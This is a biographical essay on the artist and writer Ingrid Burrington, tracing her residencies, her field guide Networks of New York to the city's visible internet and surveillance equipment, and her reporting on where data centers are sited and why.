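# Ingrid Burrington: artist and writer on the physical internet

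## Education, fellowships and the turn to internet infrastructure

Ingrid Burrington (born 1987) is an artist, writer and geographer who lives in Brooklyn, New York. Her subject is the physical internet, meaning the cables, buildings, antennas and machines that carry and store internet traffic. Her best-known work is *Networks of New York* (2016), an illustrated field guide to the network equipment on the city's streets. She has also written about data centers for *The Atlantic*, exhibited prints, taught at several colleges and earned a doctorate in geography. In *Looking In from the Outside* (2026), a conversation with the former radio reporter Todd Whitney, she says she has kept the same one-sentence artist statement for a little over a decade, describing her work as prose, maps and jokes about "places, politics, and the weird feelings people have about them."

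When someone checks email on a phone in Manhattan, the phone sends a radio signal to an antenna, probably on a rooftop or a pole within a few blocks. Equipment connected to the antenna turns the message into pulses of light and sends them through optical fiber, strands of glass about as thick as a hair. Telecommunications companies bundle the strands into cables and pull them through ducts under the street. Similar cables run beside railroads and highways, and those on the ocean floor carry nearly all the traffic between continents.

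No single company owns the whole route, so telecommunications companies connect their networks in carrier hotels, buildings where many of them house equipment. Sometimes the connection is just a cable from one company's rack to another's. The request then travels to a data center, a building full of computers that store and process data for online services, where the email sits on a disk. Data centers use a lot of electricity, for cooling as well as for the computers, and companies often build them where land and power are cheap, which may be several states away from the phone. All of this is infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as roads, power lines and cables that other activity depends on. In *The Infrastructural Power Beneath the Internet as We Know It* (2021), Burrington defines the word as "the structure beneath (infra) another thing" and points out that engineers build online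 technology in layers, so almost every layer is infrastructure to some degree. She has focused mostly on the lowest layers.

### Printmaking, maps and the Snowden stories

Burrington grew up in Silicon Valley, but her parents worked in television news and her grandparents at newspapers. In Shipwright's *Artist Profile*, a 2016 interview for the digital-art organization Rhizome, she says she had no "rapturous relationship" with computers as a child and has no photo of herself programming at five. She was 29 at the time, which fits the 1987 birth year in Eyebeam's *Ingrid Burrington*, a profile by an arts organization that hosted her twice. NOME's *Ingrid Burrington* (2017), a CV from her Berlin gallery, lists 1984 instead.

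Burrington earned her first degree, a BFA in printmaking, from the Maryland Institute College of Art in Baltimore in 2009. Her résumé also lists a concentration in book arts and a minor in art history. She made a lot of zines (small self-published booklets), and she now says that as a student she was in some ways a writer who went to art school.

An essay by the artist Robert Smithson stayed with her from those years. In 1967 he toured the industrial edge of Passaic, New Jersey, and wrote about its bridge, pipes and pumping equipment as if they were monuments. Burrington told Shipwright that her reaction was "oh okay, you can just do that," though she noted that it was easier to "just do that" as a man in the late 1960s. She learned from Smithson that describing a system in language that seems wrong for it makes people see it differently. She began programming around the time she graduated,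 when she taught herself to script a website for a project she had in mind.

Burrington often made maps in her early work. The yewknee blog post *Lifewinning* (2015), named after her website, highlights *States of Uncertainty*, a set of maps of nation states that do not technically exist. In 2013 she drew the maps at the front of Nathan Schneider's *Thank You, Anarchy*, a book about Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest encampment in lower Manhattan. By then she had left Baltimore for New York, where the Lower Manhattan Cultural Council gave her a residency in the fall of 2011. Her career has depended on residencies, in which institutions give artists space, money or equipment to work.

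Burrington turned to internet infrastructure in 2013. That June, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied to expose how widely the agency monitored phone and internet traffic. Editors needed pictures but had very little to photograph. Burrington told the newspaper Metro that the stories ran with "the worst clip art and stock photos", such as a black screen with green letters or a picture of the NSA from the 1970s. She said she did not know what the internet looked like, "but I don't think it looks like this."

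She objected to such images partly because they oversimplify, though she conceded to Shipwright that a photograph of a data center does too. She worried more that they make the subject look so intimidating that people lose interest in understanding it. She couldn't interview NSA officials or get into a government facility, but she could look at the street and ask what was under it that let her check her email as she walked.

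The dates suggest that Burrington's turn to internet infrastructure took longer than a single moment of irritation with clip art. When she joined the research institute Data & Society in the summer of 2014, she proposed to study how algorithms perceive people, which has little to do with cables. The institute later wrote that network infrastructure and internet history had been her main focus "for the past two years," so from about 2014 (Data & Society, 2016). The question dates from 2013, and she developed it into a body of work over the next year or so, with help from several hosts.

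### What the residencies made possible

The most important of Burrington's early residencies was at Eyebeam, a New York nonprofit that supports artists working with technology. Burrington arrived in spring 2014, after a fall at the Wassaic Project in upstate New York. That May, Burrington and the British artist James Bridle, another resident, gave a public talk at Eyebeam called "The Black Chamber." According to NY Art Beat's *"Eyebeam Artists One-on-One" Art Talk* (2014), the talk was about the network's black boxes, such as data centers, iPhones and drone command modules, which people use or live beside but cannot see inside. The two artists discussed the fantasies people have about these objects and some legal, technical and "magical" ways of probing them.

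Her residency project was more practical. Brooklyn Magazine's *Claustrophobia, Dark Fiber, and How to Dodge the NSA* describes it as shown at Eyebeam's showcase in early 2015, with a hand-drawn pencil map of the blocks around Chelsea Market and printed booklets. The booklets explained excavation markings (the color-coded paint on streets that shows where cables and pipes are buried) and how to tell a police camera from a private one. According to Constant's *Internet + city*, Burrington released the material as a website and a self-published book during the residency. She later expanded it into *Networks of New York* for the publisher Melville House.

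In winter 2014 Burrington was a resident at Carnegie Mellon University's STUDIO for Creative Inquiry in Pittsburgh, where she took part in Deep Lab, a group of women artists, researchers, writers and engineers concerned with privacy, surveillance and power. Eyebeam names her as a founding member. The artist Addie Wagenknecht led the first gathering in December. @greg (2015), writing for the site CreativeApplications, described it as a "book sprint", in which about a dozen people set out to write a book together in a few days. The STUDIO listed Burrington, who had no university post or employer in the technology industry, as an independent researcher.

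Two shorter stays followed, including a September 2015 residency at the Center for Land Use Interpretation, a Los Angeles organization that documents how Americans use and alter land, including quarries, dumps and test ranges. The residency suited her method. Two months later, *The Atlantic* began running her essays about a drive from Los Angeles to New York in search of the internet. The timing suggests that the residency and the essays may be connected, though neither she nor the Center says so.

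From February to June 2016 she held a fellowship at Pier 9, the San Francisco workshop of the design-software company Autodesk. Pier 9's attraction was its machinery. Lytefire, a solar-equipment company with a residency there the next year, used it to adapt its products to laser cutting, 3D printing and computer-controlled milling. Few artists could afford such equipment themselves, and she earned her living mainly by writing.

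Burrington returned to Eyebeam from October 2017 to October 2018, this time as a journalism resident in a program on trust. Eyebeam's *Open Call* offered residents a year of studio space in Brooklyn, a stipend, access to its facilities and regular critiques, and in return required them to make the resulting work open source and accessible to the public. In 2020 she joined New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program, a graduate program in creative uses of technology, through a scheme called Humans in Residence. In 2021 she had a technology residency at Pioneer Works, an arts and science center in Brooklyn.

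### Three roles at Data & Society

Her longest affiliation in these years was with Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of data-driven technology. She held three successive roles there, and profiles of her often don't distinguish between them.

Data & Society (2014) announced Burrington that June as a member of its first class of fellows, alongside sociologists, a librarian, a Microsoft attorney and an editor from the news site Quartz. In its call for applications, which the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy circulated, the institute described a typical fellowship as full time for one year and renewable. Fellows were expected to be in Manhattan and join weekly activities, but could otherwise pursue their own projects. Burrington's project was to research, write about and organize public events on how algorithms "see us" and how that changes the way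 people see themselves.

Some of what she published that year stayed close to the plan, including a May 2015 article for *The Nation* about predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. But she also kept returning to infrastructure, and in July she led a tour of lower Manhattan's visible network equipment for the radio program *Marketplace Tech*.

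She then became artist in residence at Data & Society, probably in late summer 2015. The exact date is unclear because the institute used its titles loosely. It was already calling her artist in residence in August 2014, two months after naming her a fellow, and went back to "fellow" in mid-2015. In Data & Society's *Knight Prototype Fund winners* (2015), from August, she is "our artist in residence," and in November the institute introduced her as a "former fellow and current artist in residence," a line preserved in Data & Society's *Ingrid Burrington*. She was also absent from the second class of fellows, due to start in September 2015. A change in late summer also agrees with Eyebeam's dates of 2014–2015 for the fellowship.

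As artist in residence she worked on infrastructure almost full time. The *Atlantic* essays came out between November 2015 and January 2016. The August notice announced a grant from the Knight Foundation's Prototype Fund, which she shared with Surya Mattu, an artist and engineer and an incoming fellow. They spent it on *Networks Land*, a kit for teaching young people how the internet works. The institute named her artist in residence again for the class that began in September 2016. She told Shipwright that the post was her institutional support at the time, but that most of her income came from writing. Every couple of months, a few orders for the self-published guide brought in a little more.

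Her third title was INFRA lead, which Data & Society attached to her publications from October 2017 to June 2018. Eyebeam lists her and Mattu as members of INFRA. She wrote on a wider range of subjects in this period, covering community-run networks in disasters for *New York Magazine*, maps of the internet for the art journal *e-flux*, and both a spaceport in the New Mexico desert and the history of Silicon Valley's workers for *The Atlantic*. Judging by the dates, she held this role and the second Eyebeam residency at the same time, which suggests that she made her living by combining posts.

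### Earning a living, and going back to school

Journalism gave Burrington both income and access. She told Whitney that she still bristles at calling herself a "real" journalist, since she never trained as one, but that journalism was "a very useful persona to cultivate" when she wanted Facebook to show her one of its data centers. She said the company doesn't reply to unknown artists but responds very differently to a request from *The Atlantic*.

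Teaching gave Burrington standing but little pay. She taught at the School for Poetic Computation, a small New York school for art and code, in 2016 and 2018, and at the Rhode Island School of Design in 2017–18. At the Cooper Union in New York, she taught a course on machine learning and art with the electrical engineer Sam Keene, and later an ethics course for computer science students. In 2021 she taught "Internet Geographies" online for the New School. Some of this was part-time adjunct work, which colleges usually pay for by the course. She recalls that when a class was impressed that she had a Wikipedia page, she replied that she was getting $3,500 to teach them and asked if they could move on.

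People had been telling Burrington for years to get a doctorate, but she had put it off, mostly because of horror stories she heard, some from tenured professors. In 2020 she changed her mind. She told Whitney that she lacked the resources for some research projects and could not get access to some material alone. She was also reaching the limit of what institutions would take seriously from an independent artist, and with a recession coming, she thought some "credential armor" would be a safe bet. She did not plan to move and had little hope of a tenure-track job. She found a geography professor to work with at the University of Delaware.

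She earned a master's degree there in 2023, with a thesis on where early electronics manufacturers got their minerals. She had begun part of that research a year or two before enrolling, and she says there is a "huge difference" between pursuing it independently and being able to say that a peer-reviewed journal has approved it. On this account, a doctorate works rather like the *Atlantic* byline, because it gets answers from people who would have ignored her as an artist.

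Burrington submitted her dissertation, a history of spatial software, on December 5, 2025, and defended it the following month, according to her newsletter, Perfect Sentences (2026). By then she had started two new jobs. The Social Science Research Council's *Ingrid Burrington* also lists her as a research affiliate at the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Advanced Research in Global Communication and a senior fellow at the University of Southern California's Annenberg Innovation Lab. She is an editor at large of Urban Omnibus, an online magazine about New York that the city's Architectural League has published since 2009.

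## Networks of New York and teaching people to read the network

*Networks of New York* grew out of Seeing Networks, the website from Burrington's first Eyebeam residency. She filled it with drawings and short descriptions of manhole covers, antennas, street paint and other traces of the internet in the city. In *Field Guide to the Internet Infrastructure of New York City*, the editor Matt Coneybeare reported her remark that a person standing over a manhole cover might not want to pull up a website on a phone. Her solution was a printed book, which readers could preorder for $25.

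The research took more legwork than she expected. "I assumed it was already public knowledge," she says in Brooklyn Magazine's *Seeing Networks*, but companies would tell her very little about their own cables. According to Hyperallergic's *A Field Guide to the Invisible Internet Infrastructure of NYC*, she read guides from the city's transportation and technology departments, as well as franchise agreements with telecommunications companies. To learn the rest, she asked people working in open manholes and matched the painted abbreviations with company logos.

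She raised the money for the self-published 2015 guide on Kickstarter, according to Untapped Cities' *Cities 101* (2016), and the attention led to the Melville House edition, published on August 30, 2016. That edition has more than 50 illustrations. LightSail's catalog lists it at 112 pages and the Canadian Centre for Architecture's library record at 102, probably because the library record leaves out unnumbered pages.

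Burrington's book advises readers to start "somewhere just below the ground up" (quoted in Steele, 2025, *internet walking tours*). Below ground are the cables and ducts, which a pedestrian can only infer from the paint and metal covers above them. At street level there are control boxes, sensors and police cameras. Higher up are the antennas on poles and roofs, and the large buildings where the cables meet. She draws each object and explains what it does and, often, which company or agency put it there. Some are hard to spot even with a picture, such as a group of cell antennas above a restaurant, painted to match the bricks behind them.

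### From an orange mark to a carrier hotel

Burrington likes to begin her walks at 111 Eighth Avenue, a building that fills a city block. An earlier owner used it as a carrier hotel, and Google bought it for $1.8 billion in 2010. When she took Untapped Cities there just before the 2016 edition came out, fresh paint on the sidewalk led out from the building's walls.

American utilities use a shared color code to mark what lies under a street. 99% Invisible's *Colorful Language* lists orange for telecommunications, red for electric power, yellow for gas and blue for drinking water. Among the written labels, FO or FOC means fiber-optic cable, CATV means cable television, and "shallow cover" is a warning to digging crews that the lines are close to the surface. The marks outside Google also showed that AT&T, Sprint, RCN and Time Warner had lines in the same stretch of sidewalk.

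Crews paint markings on a street when somebody is about to dig it up, so an unmarked street may have as much fiber under it as a marked one. Burrington told Vice that Berlin has fewer markings than New York because it has less construction.

Manhole covers last longer than paint, and sometimes longer than the companies named on them. Outside the AT&T Long Distance Building in lower Manhattan, some covers still have the name of the electric utility ConEd, whose fiber network passed to RCN and then to Lighttower. On Hudson Street nearby, Burrington pointed out a cluster of covers marked ECS, for Empire City Subway, where "subway" means a system of ducts for wires. After the Great Blizzard of 1888 brought down much of the city's overhead wiring, the company got a mandate to build underground ducts in Manhattan and the Bronx. Burrington's caption in TechRepublic's *Gallery* dates the company's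 founding to 1891.

The Bell telephone company later took a majority stake in Empire City Subway, which by 2016 was a subsidiary of Verizon. The old New York Telephone Company, which had built the ducts in the other boroughs, had also become part of Verizon. Burrington told Untapped Cities that to lay new fiber underground, "technically you have to go through Verizon." This applies even to companies competing for Verizon's customers. A pedestrian couldn't work that out from three letters on a piece of iron, so the guide needs its text as much as its drawings.

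Room in the ducts is scarce, partly on purpose. In Inverse's *Want to See the Physical Internet?*, Burrington recalls a Verizon worker telling her from an open manhole that if he took cables out, Time Warner could put cables in, and that Verizon "doesn't really like that." This is one worker's account of his employer, but Untapped Cities also heard on its walk that companies leave dead wires in place to keep the space.

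The Hudson Street covers are close to number 60, a carrier hotel that began as the Western Union telegraph building. Western Union and AT&T once did a lot of business together, so conduits connect 60 Hudson Street to the AT&T building. Internet companies rent space at 60 Hudson Street and run cables through these conduits to reach the network inside the AT&T building "without having to negotiate anything with AT&T," as Burrington put it. She called this a "convenient hack."

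The same streets also have equipment for watching people. In September 2016, she led a reporter around the financial district for The Intercept's *A Walking Tour of New York's Massive Surveillance Network*. They stopped at the green boxes that control traffic lights and collect data from cameras, toll-tag scanners and radar sensors. Some boxes have a small dome on top, which is a router for a citywide wireless network that the Department of Homeland Security funded for emergency services. The network launched in 2009 and had failed within two years. By 2016 it was used mostly for water meters and traffic studies.

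The police system was in better condition. At 55 Broadway, Burrington showed the reporter the home of the Domain Awareness System, which pools information from police cameras, license plate readers and other sensors. Microsoft built it with the city and sells the software elsewhere, giving New York a share of the profits. Burrington said some of the cameras belong to private companies, including Goldman Sachs and Pfizer. In a filmed walk for Vice, she explained that one camera may not be much use, but cameras all over a city can track a person's movements. This tracking depends on the connection between the cameras, which a person looking up at one of them can't see.

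### How readers took it

Joe Shaw (2017), writing in the LSE Review of Books, called *Networks of New York* "probably the type of book that everyone should read." Shaw, then a doctoral student at Oxford, liked how plainly Burrington shows that the internet is "mostly just a bunch of wires in holes," and that the hard part is untangling which companies have owned the wires. He was especially interested in dark fiber, cable that companies bury before anyone needs it so that they can sell or rent it later. Shaw took this to mean that the internet is as open to speculation and rent-seeking as housing.

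His reservation was that the book "does not go into too much detail." For more, he recommended the geographers Stephen Graham, on internet infrastructure, and Erik Swyngedouw, on water. Barker was blunter in *Networks of New York*, a short review on his own site. He thought the book might take half an hour to read and recommended *Tubes* instead to anyone who wanted to know how internet infrastructure works. Both are right about the limits, though a book for identifying things on a sidewalk has to be short enough to carry. Working Library's *Networks of New York* found more in the book, arguing that a reader who learns the signs will also notice how few corporations have controlled the city's communications for a century.

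Penguin Random House's page for *Networks of New York* quotes Ross Andersen of *The Atlantic* calling Burrington "the premier infrastructure writer in America." Andersen was an editor at the magazine, which had recently published her essays, so he was not a neutral judge.

### The 2026 edition

The book eventually went out of print. In June 2026 Burrington announced in her newsletter, Perfect Sentences (2026), that she had got the rights back and would publish a revised edition herself. By October 4, according to Perfect Sentences, she had spent a weekend and most of a week mailing out copies, working through hundreds of pre-orders.

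Burrington told Whitney that ten years earlier she had to explain what a data center was and persuade people that it was worth knowing about. In 2026, few people need convincing that the internet is part of real life. In the same conversation, published a few weeks before the mailing, she described her plans for the new edition, which focused less on finding the internet than on who runs it.

One of her examples was NYC Mesh, a volunteer network whose members put antennas on their roofs and relay one another's traffic. In 2015 it was "a handful of guys" in the East Village, and she feels bad about leaving it out of the first version. She now describes it as more or less a small internet provider that covers at least three boroughs. According to its *Press* page, NYC Mesh won a state grant of $898,035 in July 2026.

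She was also excited about a program in which the city's housing department and the New York Public Library are building their own network for low-income tenants. Broadband Breakfast's *New York Housing Authority Connects Residents with Free Internet* (2026) reported that the partners had just broken ground on a pilot for at least 2,200 households in 35 buildings. In May, the New York City Mayor's Office announced $2 million in federal money to expand the partnership's work in the Bronx. These numbers are small for a city where one in four residents has no home broadband, usually because of the cost, according to a state comptroller's finding cited in Community Networks' *New York City Expands Free Wireless, But Missed Opportunities Loom Large*.

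Her counterexample was LinkNYC, which replaced old phone booths with free Wi-Fi kiosks. The kiosks were new when the 2016 edition appeared, and The Intercept worried that their private operator was largely immune to public records requests. A decade later, Burrington complained that LinkNYC was supposed to narrow the gap between people with and without internet access, and "instead, we have ads on screens."

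A rooftop antenna and a street-corner kiosk are equally easy to spot. Burrington puts these projects side by side to show readers that a city can choose between different ways of running the internet. In the earlier walks, the story was usually about one company buying another.

### Walks, kits and courses

The guide partly grew out of Burrington making her friends stop and look at things on the street. "But me pointing at stuff doesn't scale," she told Whitney, and with a book everyone can do the tour. She still leads tours and expects to for the rest of her life. She ran free afternoon tours at the New Museum's Ideas City festival, and the museum's *Workshops and panel discussions* listed them as lessons in spotting fiber-optic cables, cell towers and carrier hotels. She designed a route with Aslak Ransby and Janet Gunter for a 2018 event in Copenhagen, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's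 *Copenhagen Internet Infrastructure Walk* (2021). For the new edition, she scheduled October walks from the Museum of the Moving Image in Queens and Pioneer Works in Brooklyn.

Other people have copied the format, which suggests it works without her. Someone made a *Networks of Philly*. Steele has led walks in London since 2025 and credits Burrington and the artist Mario Santamaría. Ultralight School's *Transmissions* advertised three summer walks through Times Square, Midtown and the financial district, led by the writer Alex Wolfe and the designer Laurel Schwulst, who were partly inspired by Burrington's book.

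*Networks Land*, a kit that Burrington made with Surya Mattu, won a Knight grant in 2015 under the title "Network Geography 101." Data & Society described the project as teaching people "what the Internet is actually made of," and released the finished kit in March 2016. The kit is mainly for 11- to 14-year-olds and relies on physical objects, field trips and games. Burrington and Mattu tried out the material at an after-school program in a Brooklyn middle school and at the Radical Networks conference, among other places.

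Burrington and Mattu gave their reasons in a statement reproduced in *Interactive Activities*, a later set of course materials. Teachers tend to treat the physical network and its governance as impractical knowledge, because knowing where "the cloud" is won't help anyone write code. Burrington and Mattu thought this was a problem. They argued that if neither a computer scientist nor an eleven-year-old can explain how data physically travels, people will know the internet only as a screen that feeds them content and advertising. They wanted students to be able to work out "if and how those systems could change."

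According to Burrington's résumé, she and Mattu adapted some of the kit's modules and wrote new ones for Computer Science For All, a New York City education department program for public schools. The résumé doesn't include the number of schools that used them. *Interactive Activities* adapts the kit for other classrooms, with students taking turns in roles such as note taker and timekeeper. Burrington and Mattu also taught data investigation to activists, journalists and human rights researchers at a week-long camp in Montenegro in July 2017. INFRA, the group they both belonged to, is short for the Initiative for Near Futures, Research, and Art, according to a biography on the Platform Co-op site.

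Her courses for adults covered much more than the network infrastructure visible from the street. In 2016 she taught "Architectural History of Computing" twice at the School for Poetic Computation, covering New York's internet history and the geography and politics of data centers. She returned in 2018 to teach "Networked Terraforming," a workshop on the minerals and other materials that the internet depends on. In "Internet Geographies," her New School course, students learned about networks and supply chains and built their own web maps in JavaScript.

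### Does seeing it help?

Burrington told The Intercept in 2016 that when people take infrastructure for granted, they "lose the ability to make decisions about how it's used." This sounds plausible, since nobody objects to a camera they haven't noticed. But she already knew from experience that noticing a camera does not by itself give people a say over it.

Burrington probably knew as much about the city's visible network equipment as anyone outside the industry, but she couldn't get the locations of the police department's cameras. The city refused her public records request on the grounds that the information could help criminals, and she contested the refusal and lost. Along the way she realized that even a complete answer would have left out unmarked cameras, as well as private ones whose owners could hand footage to the police. Mapping everything would take a huge effort, and the map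 would soon be out of date.

Looking at equipment can also give the wrong idea of what it does. Burrington complained of "boondoggles" in which the equipment doesn't work as intended, and mentioned a long-delayed plan for subway cameras that had ended in a lawsuit between Lockheed Martin and the transit authority. Equipment can also do more than it appears to. According to *The Price of Free WiFi*, an article on surveillance in public housing, the Domain Awareness System now receives live footage from cameras in public-housing buildings. Tenants presumably couldn't tell this by looking at the cameras.

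Burrington's stated aim for the book was the modest one of "fostering curiosity." She suggested that people could then organize to get data, for example to compare high-speed internet access between neighborhoods or look for evidence of over-policing. Her aim is easier to defend than the idea that visibility itself is a kind of power, because residents who know that Verizon owns the ducts can at least direct their complaints to that company.

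Some advocates of community networks think people need to own the equipment first. The Center for Digital Humanities at Princeton's *New Publication Details Cooperative Broadband and Community-Supported Infrastructure* (2026) quotes a chapter on neighborhood cooperatives that run their own local networks. The chapter argues that communities that own and control the last stretch of the connection will be better equipped to push for changes in how others use and regulate the technology. This is a theory of change that still needs testing, but NYC Mesh gives it some support. Its volunteers can decide where the next antenna goes and send a signal from roof to roof without asking Verizon for space in a duct. The field guide helps explain why that is an advantage, although nothing suggests that NYC Mesh got the idea from Burrington.

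By 2026 she had grown critical of how people describe this kind of work. She told Whitney that projects meant to demystify technology often have "an unhealthy reliance on the trope of invisibility," and singled out the phrase "making visible the invisible." Wireless signals and air quality are invisible, but people can see cables and antennas and overlook them because somebody has hidden them or described them too abstractly. The criticism also applies to her own early interviews. In 2015 she told Vice that the guide was about paying attention to "a lot of the things that are invisible." The distinction is still useful, because people need an instrument or an expert to detect something invisible, but they can find something overlooked themselves once they know what to look for.

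Burrington wants the field guide to get people outside, and she likes how a guide makes them look differently at the place where they live, especially in a big city, where people ignore their surroundings to get through the day. In Gizmodo's *How to See the Internet Hiding in Plain Sight*, she says that analyzing the systems at a single intersection is "a really fun thing."

The fun in Burrington's work has a serious purpose. Around 2013 and 2014, much of the art about computers had a grim hacker style and carried the message that people should encrypt everything. Burrington thinks the Snowden documents deserved more attention than they got, but she also thinks this style "weirdly fetishizes the surveillance" and makes people feel powerless. People who feel powerless are unlikely to file a records request or go to a meeting about broadband. She admits her jokes may also be a way of coping.

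Humor also keeps her from posing as an explorer. In his essay "Mother Earth Mother Board," the novelist Neal Stephenson called himself a "hacker tourist." For a talk in 2016, Burrington put the *Wired* cover for that essay on a slide with a Caspar David Friedrich painting of a man staring at a mountain. She saw the same conquering hero in both and said she would rather be a pilgrim, someone who travels to learn respect for a thing. She reminded Whitney that *The Canterbury Tales* is about a pilgrimage and is also really funny.

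## Data centers as places: reporting and exhibitions

In the fall of 2013, Burrington drove around northern Virginia looking for the places where companies keep people's data. She described the trip in *The cloud is not the territory* (2014), an essay for Creative Time Reports and the news site Waging Nonviolence, which states her argument about data centers most plainly. The data that technology companies describe as "in the cloud" is stored on servers, computers that send it out on request. The phrase makes the data sound weightless and far away, but Burrington argues that the servers and the cables between them are "in specific places for specific reasons."

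Companies had several reasons to build data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia. Defense contractors had settled near Dulles airport, and by the early 1990s the region had a large piece of the internet's backbone, the long-distance fiber and the routers that direct traffic along it. It also had MAE-East, one of the first exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another. A data center close to an exchange can answer requests a few milliseconds sooner than competitors farther away. A county brochure advertised industrial electricity at 28 percent below the national average, and Virginia exempted computers, chillers and backup generators from sales tax.

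In January 2013, Corporate Office Properties Trust, a real-estate company that builds for defense contractors, announced that it had bought 34 acres in the county for $14 million, with Amazon as the main tenant. A brochure for the land mentioned three power substations nearby and a plant that could supply recycled water for cooling. The project would bring an estimated $300 million in investment but only 45 jobs. When Burrington visited, the site was still mostly dirt. Across the road, builders were putting up housing for retirees, which made some sense to her in a place that needed so few workers.

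She had set out to understand surveillance, and she admitted that visiting data centers to do so was "like studying rook design to understand chess." A building's location can't show who reads the data inside, but it leads to people whose decisions the public can influence, such as the county officials who recruit data centers and the utilities that sell them power. Burrington wrote that none of these people is directly responsible for mass surveillance, though they help keep it running. She thought the owners of internet infrastructure should have to explain it to the public, as should the owners of highways and water systems. When she got home, she retraced her route using the location data her phone had been sending to Google all day, possibly to a server in northern Virginia.

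### From Los Angeles to Iowa

Two years later, Burrington made the same argument in a series of about fifteen articles for *The Atlantic*, reported on a trip across the country. She traveled with a friend named Sam and started in an old lab at UCLA, one of the first four sites on ARPANET, the Defense Department network that preceded the internet. The site dotat.at, which collects links, preserves the articles' subheadings in order. Burrington had already written for the magazine that August about a weekend in Atlanta at the International Utility Locate Rodeo, where people compete to find buried cables and pipes.

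Rain soon held them up, and Burrington used the delay to define her terms. Data & Society quotes her remark that driving toward storm clouds is "a great rhetorical device" for a trip to see the cloud. She then wrote about who owns and builds submarine cables, and about Point Arena, a small town on the California coast. A cable that connects the United States to the global internet runs next to the town, yet few residents had broadband, because a company would not earn back the cost of running fiber to so few homes. Burrington answered that by this measure, building bridges or roads makes no sense either. Point Arena complicates her argument, because old cables attracted data centers to Virginia, but this cable did very little for the people living beside it.

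After an article on data centers overseas, which attributed their locations to "cold weather, taxes, and sovereignty," Burrington went to see the NSA's data center in Bluffdale, Utah. She was reluctant because other reporters had made the same trip after the Snowden stories. Her article, reprinted by Nextgov as *Why Is NSA's Largest Data Center in the Middle of a Desert?* (2015), is about why the data center is there, a question few of them had asked.

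Utah's economic development corporation recommends the state to data-center companies for its isolation, lack of natural disasters and closeness to the internet backbone. Utah also had old military ties. The University of Utah was another of the first four ARPANET sites, largely because the computer scientist David C. Evans had moved there from Berkeley and brought his Defense Department contacts with him. When the NSA came to build its data center in Bluffdale, it worked with the university on a certificate program for data-center engineers. Bluffdale gave the agency very low water rates in 2011, hoping that the new water line would attract contractors and housing, but the contractors don't seem to have come. By 2014 the data center was reportedly using 1.7 million gallons of water a day during a drought, and a bill to restrict its supply failed.

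Burrington found conditions that made Utah suitable, but other states could have offered several of them, and none of this is evidence of how the NSA chose the site. Her account better explains why Bluffdale agreed, since the small city wanted a water line and the deal looked like a good way to get one.

Burrington wrote in *How Railroad History Shaped Internet History* (2015) that "networks tend to follow networks," and her strongest example was Iowa. The Union Pacific's part of the first transcontinental railroad began in Council Bluffs, where Google later built a data center. The blog post *From railroads to the internet, same land* (2015) quotes her explanation that Google "came for the fiber," which runs parallel to the state's railroads and interstates. A railroad controls a continuous strip of land, so a telecommunications company can make one deal with the railroad instead of hundreds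 with farmers. Sprint grew out of the Southern Pacific Railroad's internal communications network. When thelakelander posted the article's opening on a Jacksonville forum, another member added that Southern Pacific had a railcar that could lay fiber as it moved, and that the carriers could use the power already there for the signals.

Old routes only partly explained why so many data centers were in Iowa, where Microsoft and Facebook had also built. Burrington's *Why Are There So Many Data Centers in Iowa?* (2015) gives the full list of reasons in its subheading: "Networks, land, power, and taxes."

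### Inside Facebook, outside Amazon

Facebook was the only large company that answered Burrington's tour requests right away, and *The Atlantic*'s name helped. She and Sam toured its 202-acre site in Altoona, Iowa, for nearly three hours, though the tour was meant to last one. Her account, which a blog reposted as *Lets Have A Look Inside The Facebook Data Center* (2016), begins with a corridor of pictures that runs from a handprint on a cave wall to a Facebook "like" icon. The regional manager, Ken Patchett, told her, "You are a branding engine," and she wrote it in her notebook in big block letters.

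The building is mostly a machine for moving air. Outside air comes in through walls of filters on an upper floor and cools the servers below. Sealed spaces between the racks trap the hot air and send it back up. Facebook had stripped its servers down to bare motherboards and cables and shared the designs with other companies through the Open Compute Project. More than 30,000 miles of fiber ran along the ceiling of the server room. About 100 people worked at the data center full time.

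When Burrington asked how much of the data center's electricity came from wind, she was told "all of it." She explained more carefully that Facebook had paid for a wind farm that fed the regional grid, and that the farm's output roughly offset what the data center used.

Burrington liked the people and thought the engineering was good for the internet as a whole, but she worried about dependence on Facebook. The early internet ran over telephone lines and later absorbed much of the telephone system, and she thought Facebook might do the same to the internet. Facebook's free service in India had given people access to selected sites, which critics said violated net neutrality, the principle that a network should treat all traffic alike. Burrington acknowledged that her concerns might be the "alarmist gripes of a curmudgeon." In another article that month, about net neutrality and American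 phone companies, she found "something stomach-twisting" about a company offering free video streaming while charging for the data used to fill out an online job application.

The tour also led to an article about energy, *The Environmental Toll of a Netflix Binge* (2015). Data-center managers like to quote their power-usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is the total power a building draws divided by the power its computers use. A building that draws 12 megawatts for 10 megawatts of computing has a PUE of 1.2, and a perfect score is 1. The historian Nathan Ensmenger told Burrington the metric was "atrocious." A data center can have an excellent PUE while running on coal power, and the ratio doesn't show its total electricity use.

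Burrington calculated some totals herself and got one badly wrong. Google had said that its data centers used 0.01 percent of the world's electricity, and she calculated that this was about as much as Turkey used. The world used 19,710 billion kilowatt-hours in 2012, so 0.01 percent is about 2 billion, roughly a hundredth of Turkey's consumption. She probably multiplied by 0.01 and forgot the percent sign. She said that the number seemed "impossibly high," and pointed out that Google had reported a draw of 260 million watts in 2011. That is about 2.3 billion kilowatt-hours over a year, so Google's two figures were consistent and she was right to doubt her result.

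She was also wary of an estimate that streaming an hour of video a week on a smartphone uses more power in a year than a new refrigerator, because a coal-industry group had sponsored it. A later Popular Science article, *Worried your Netflix binge is killing the planet?*, cited an expert who said most such claims are exaggerated. Burrington didn't want to shame viewers anyway. She was more interested in the bargaining power of large companies such as Google, which had pressed Duke Energy in North Carolina to create a renewable-energy program. Smaller companies usually couldn't do this alone. Switch, in Las Vegas, got renewable power from its utility only after Apple had demanded it.

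Amazon, the subject of the last article, gave no tours and declined to comment, so Burrington looked for traces of Vadata, its data center subsidiary. In *Why Amazon's Data Centers Are Hidden in US Spy Country* (2016), as Defense One titled its reprint, she explains that she found addresses on Google Maps and in local government paperwork, including utility fines and tax deals. One data center was next door to a pet resort. She found the address of another in a news report about a fire at a construction site, which was across the street from the retirement community she had seen in 2013.

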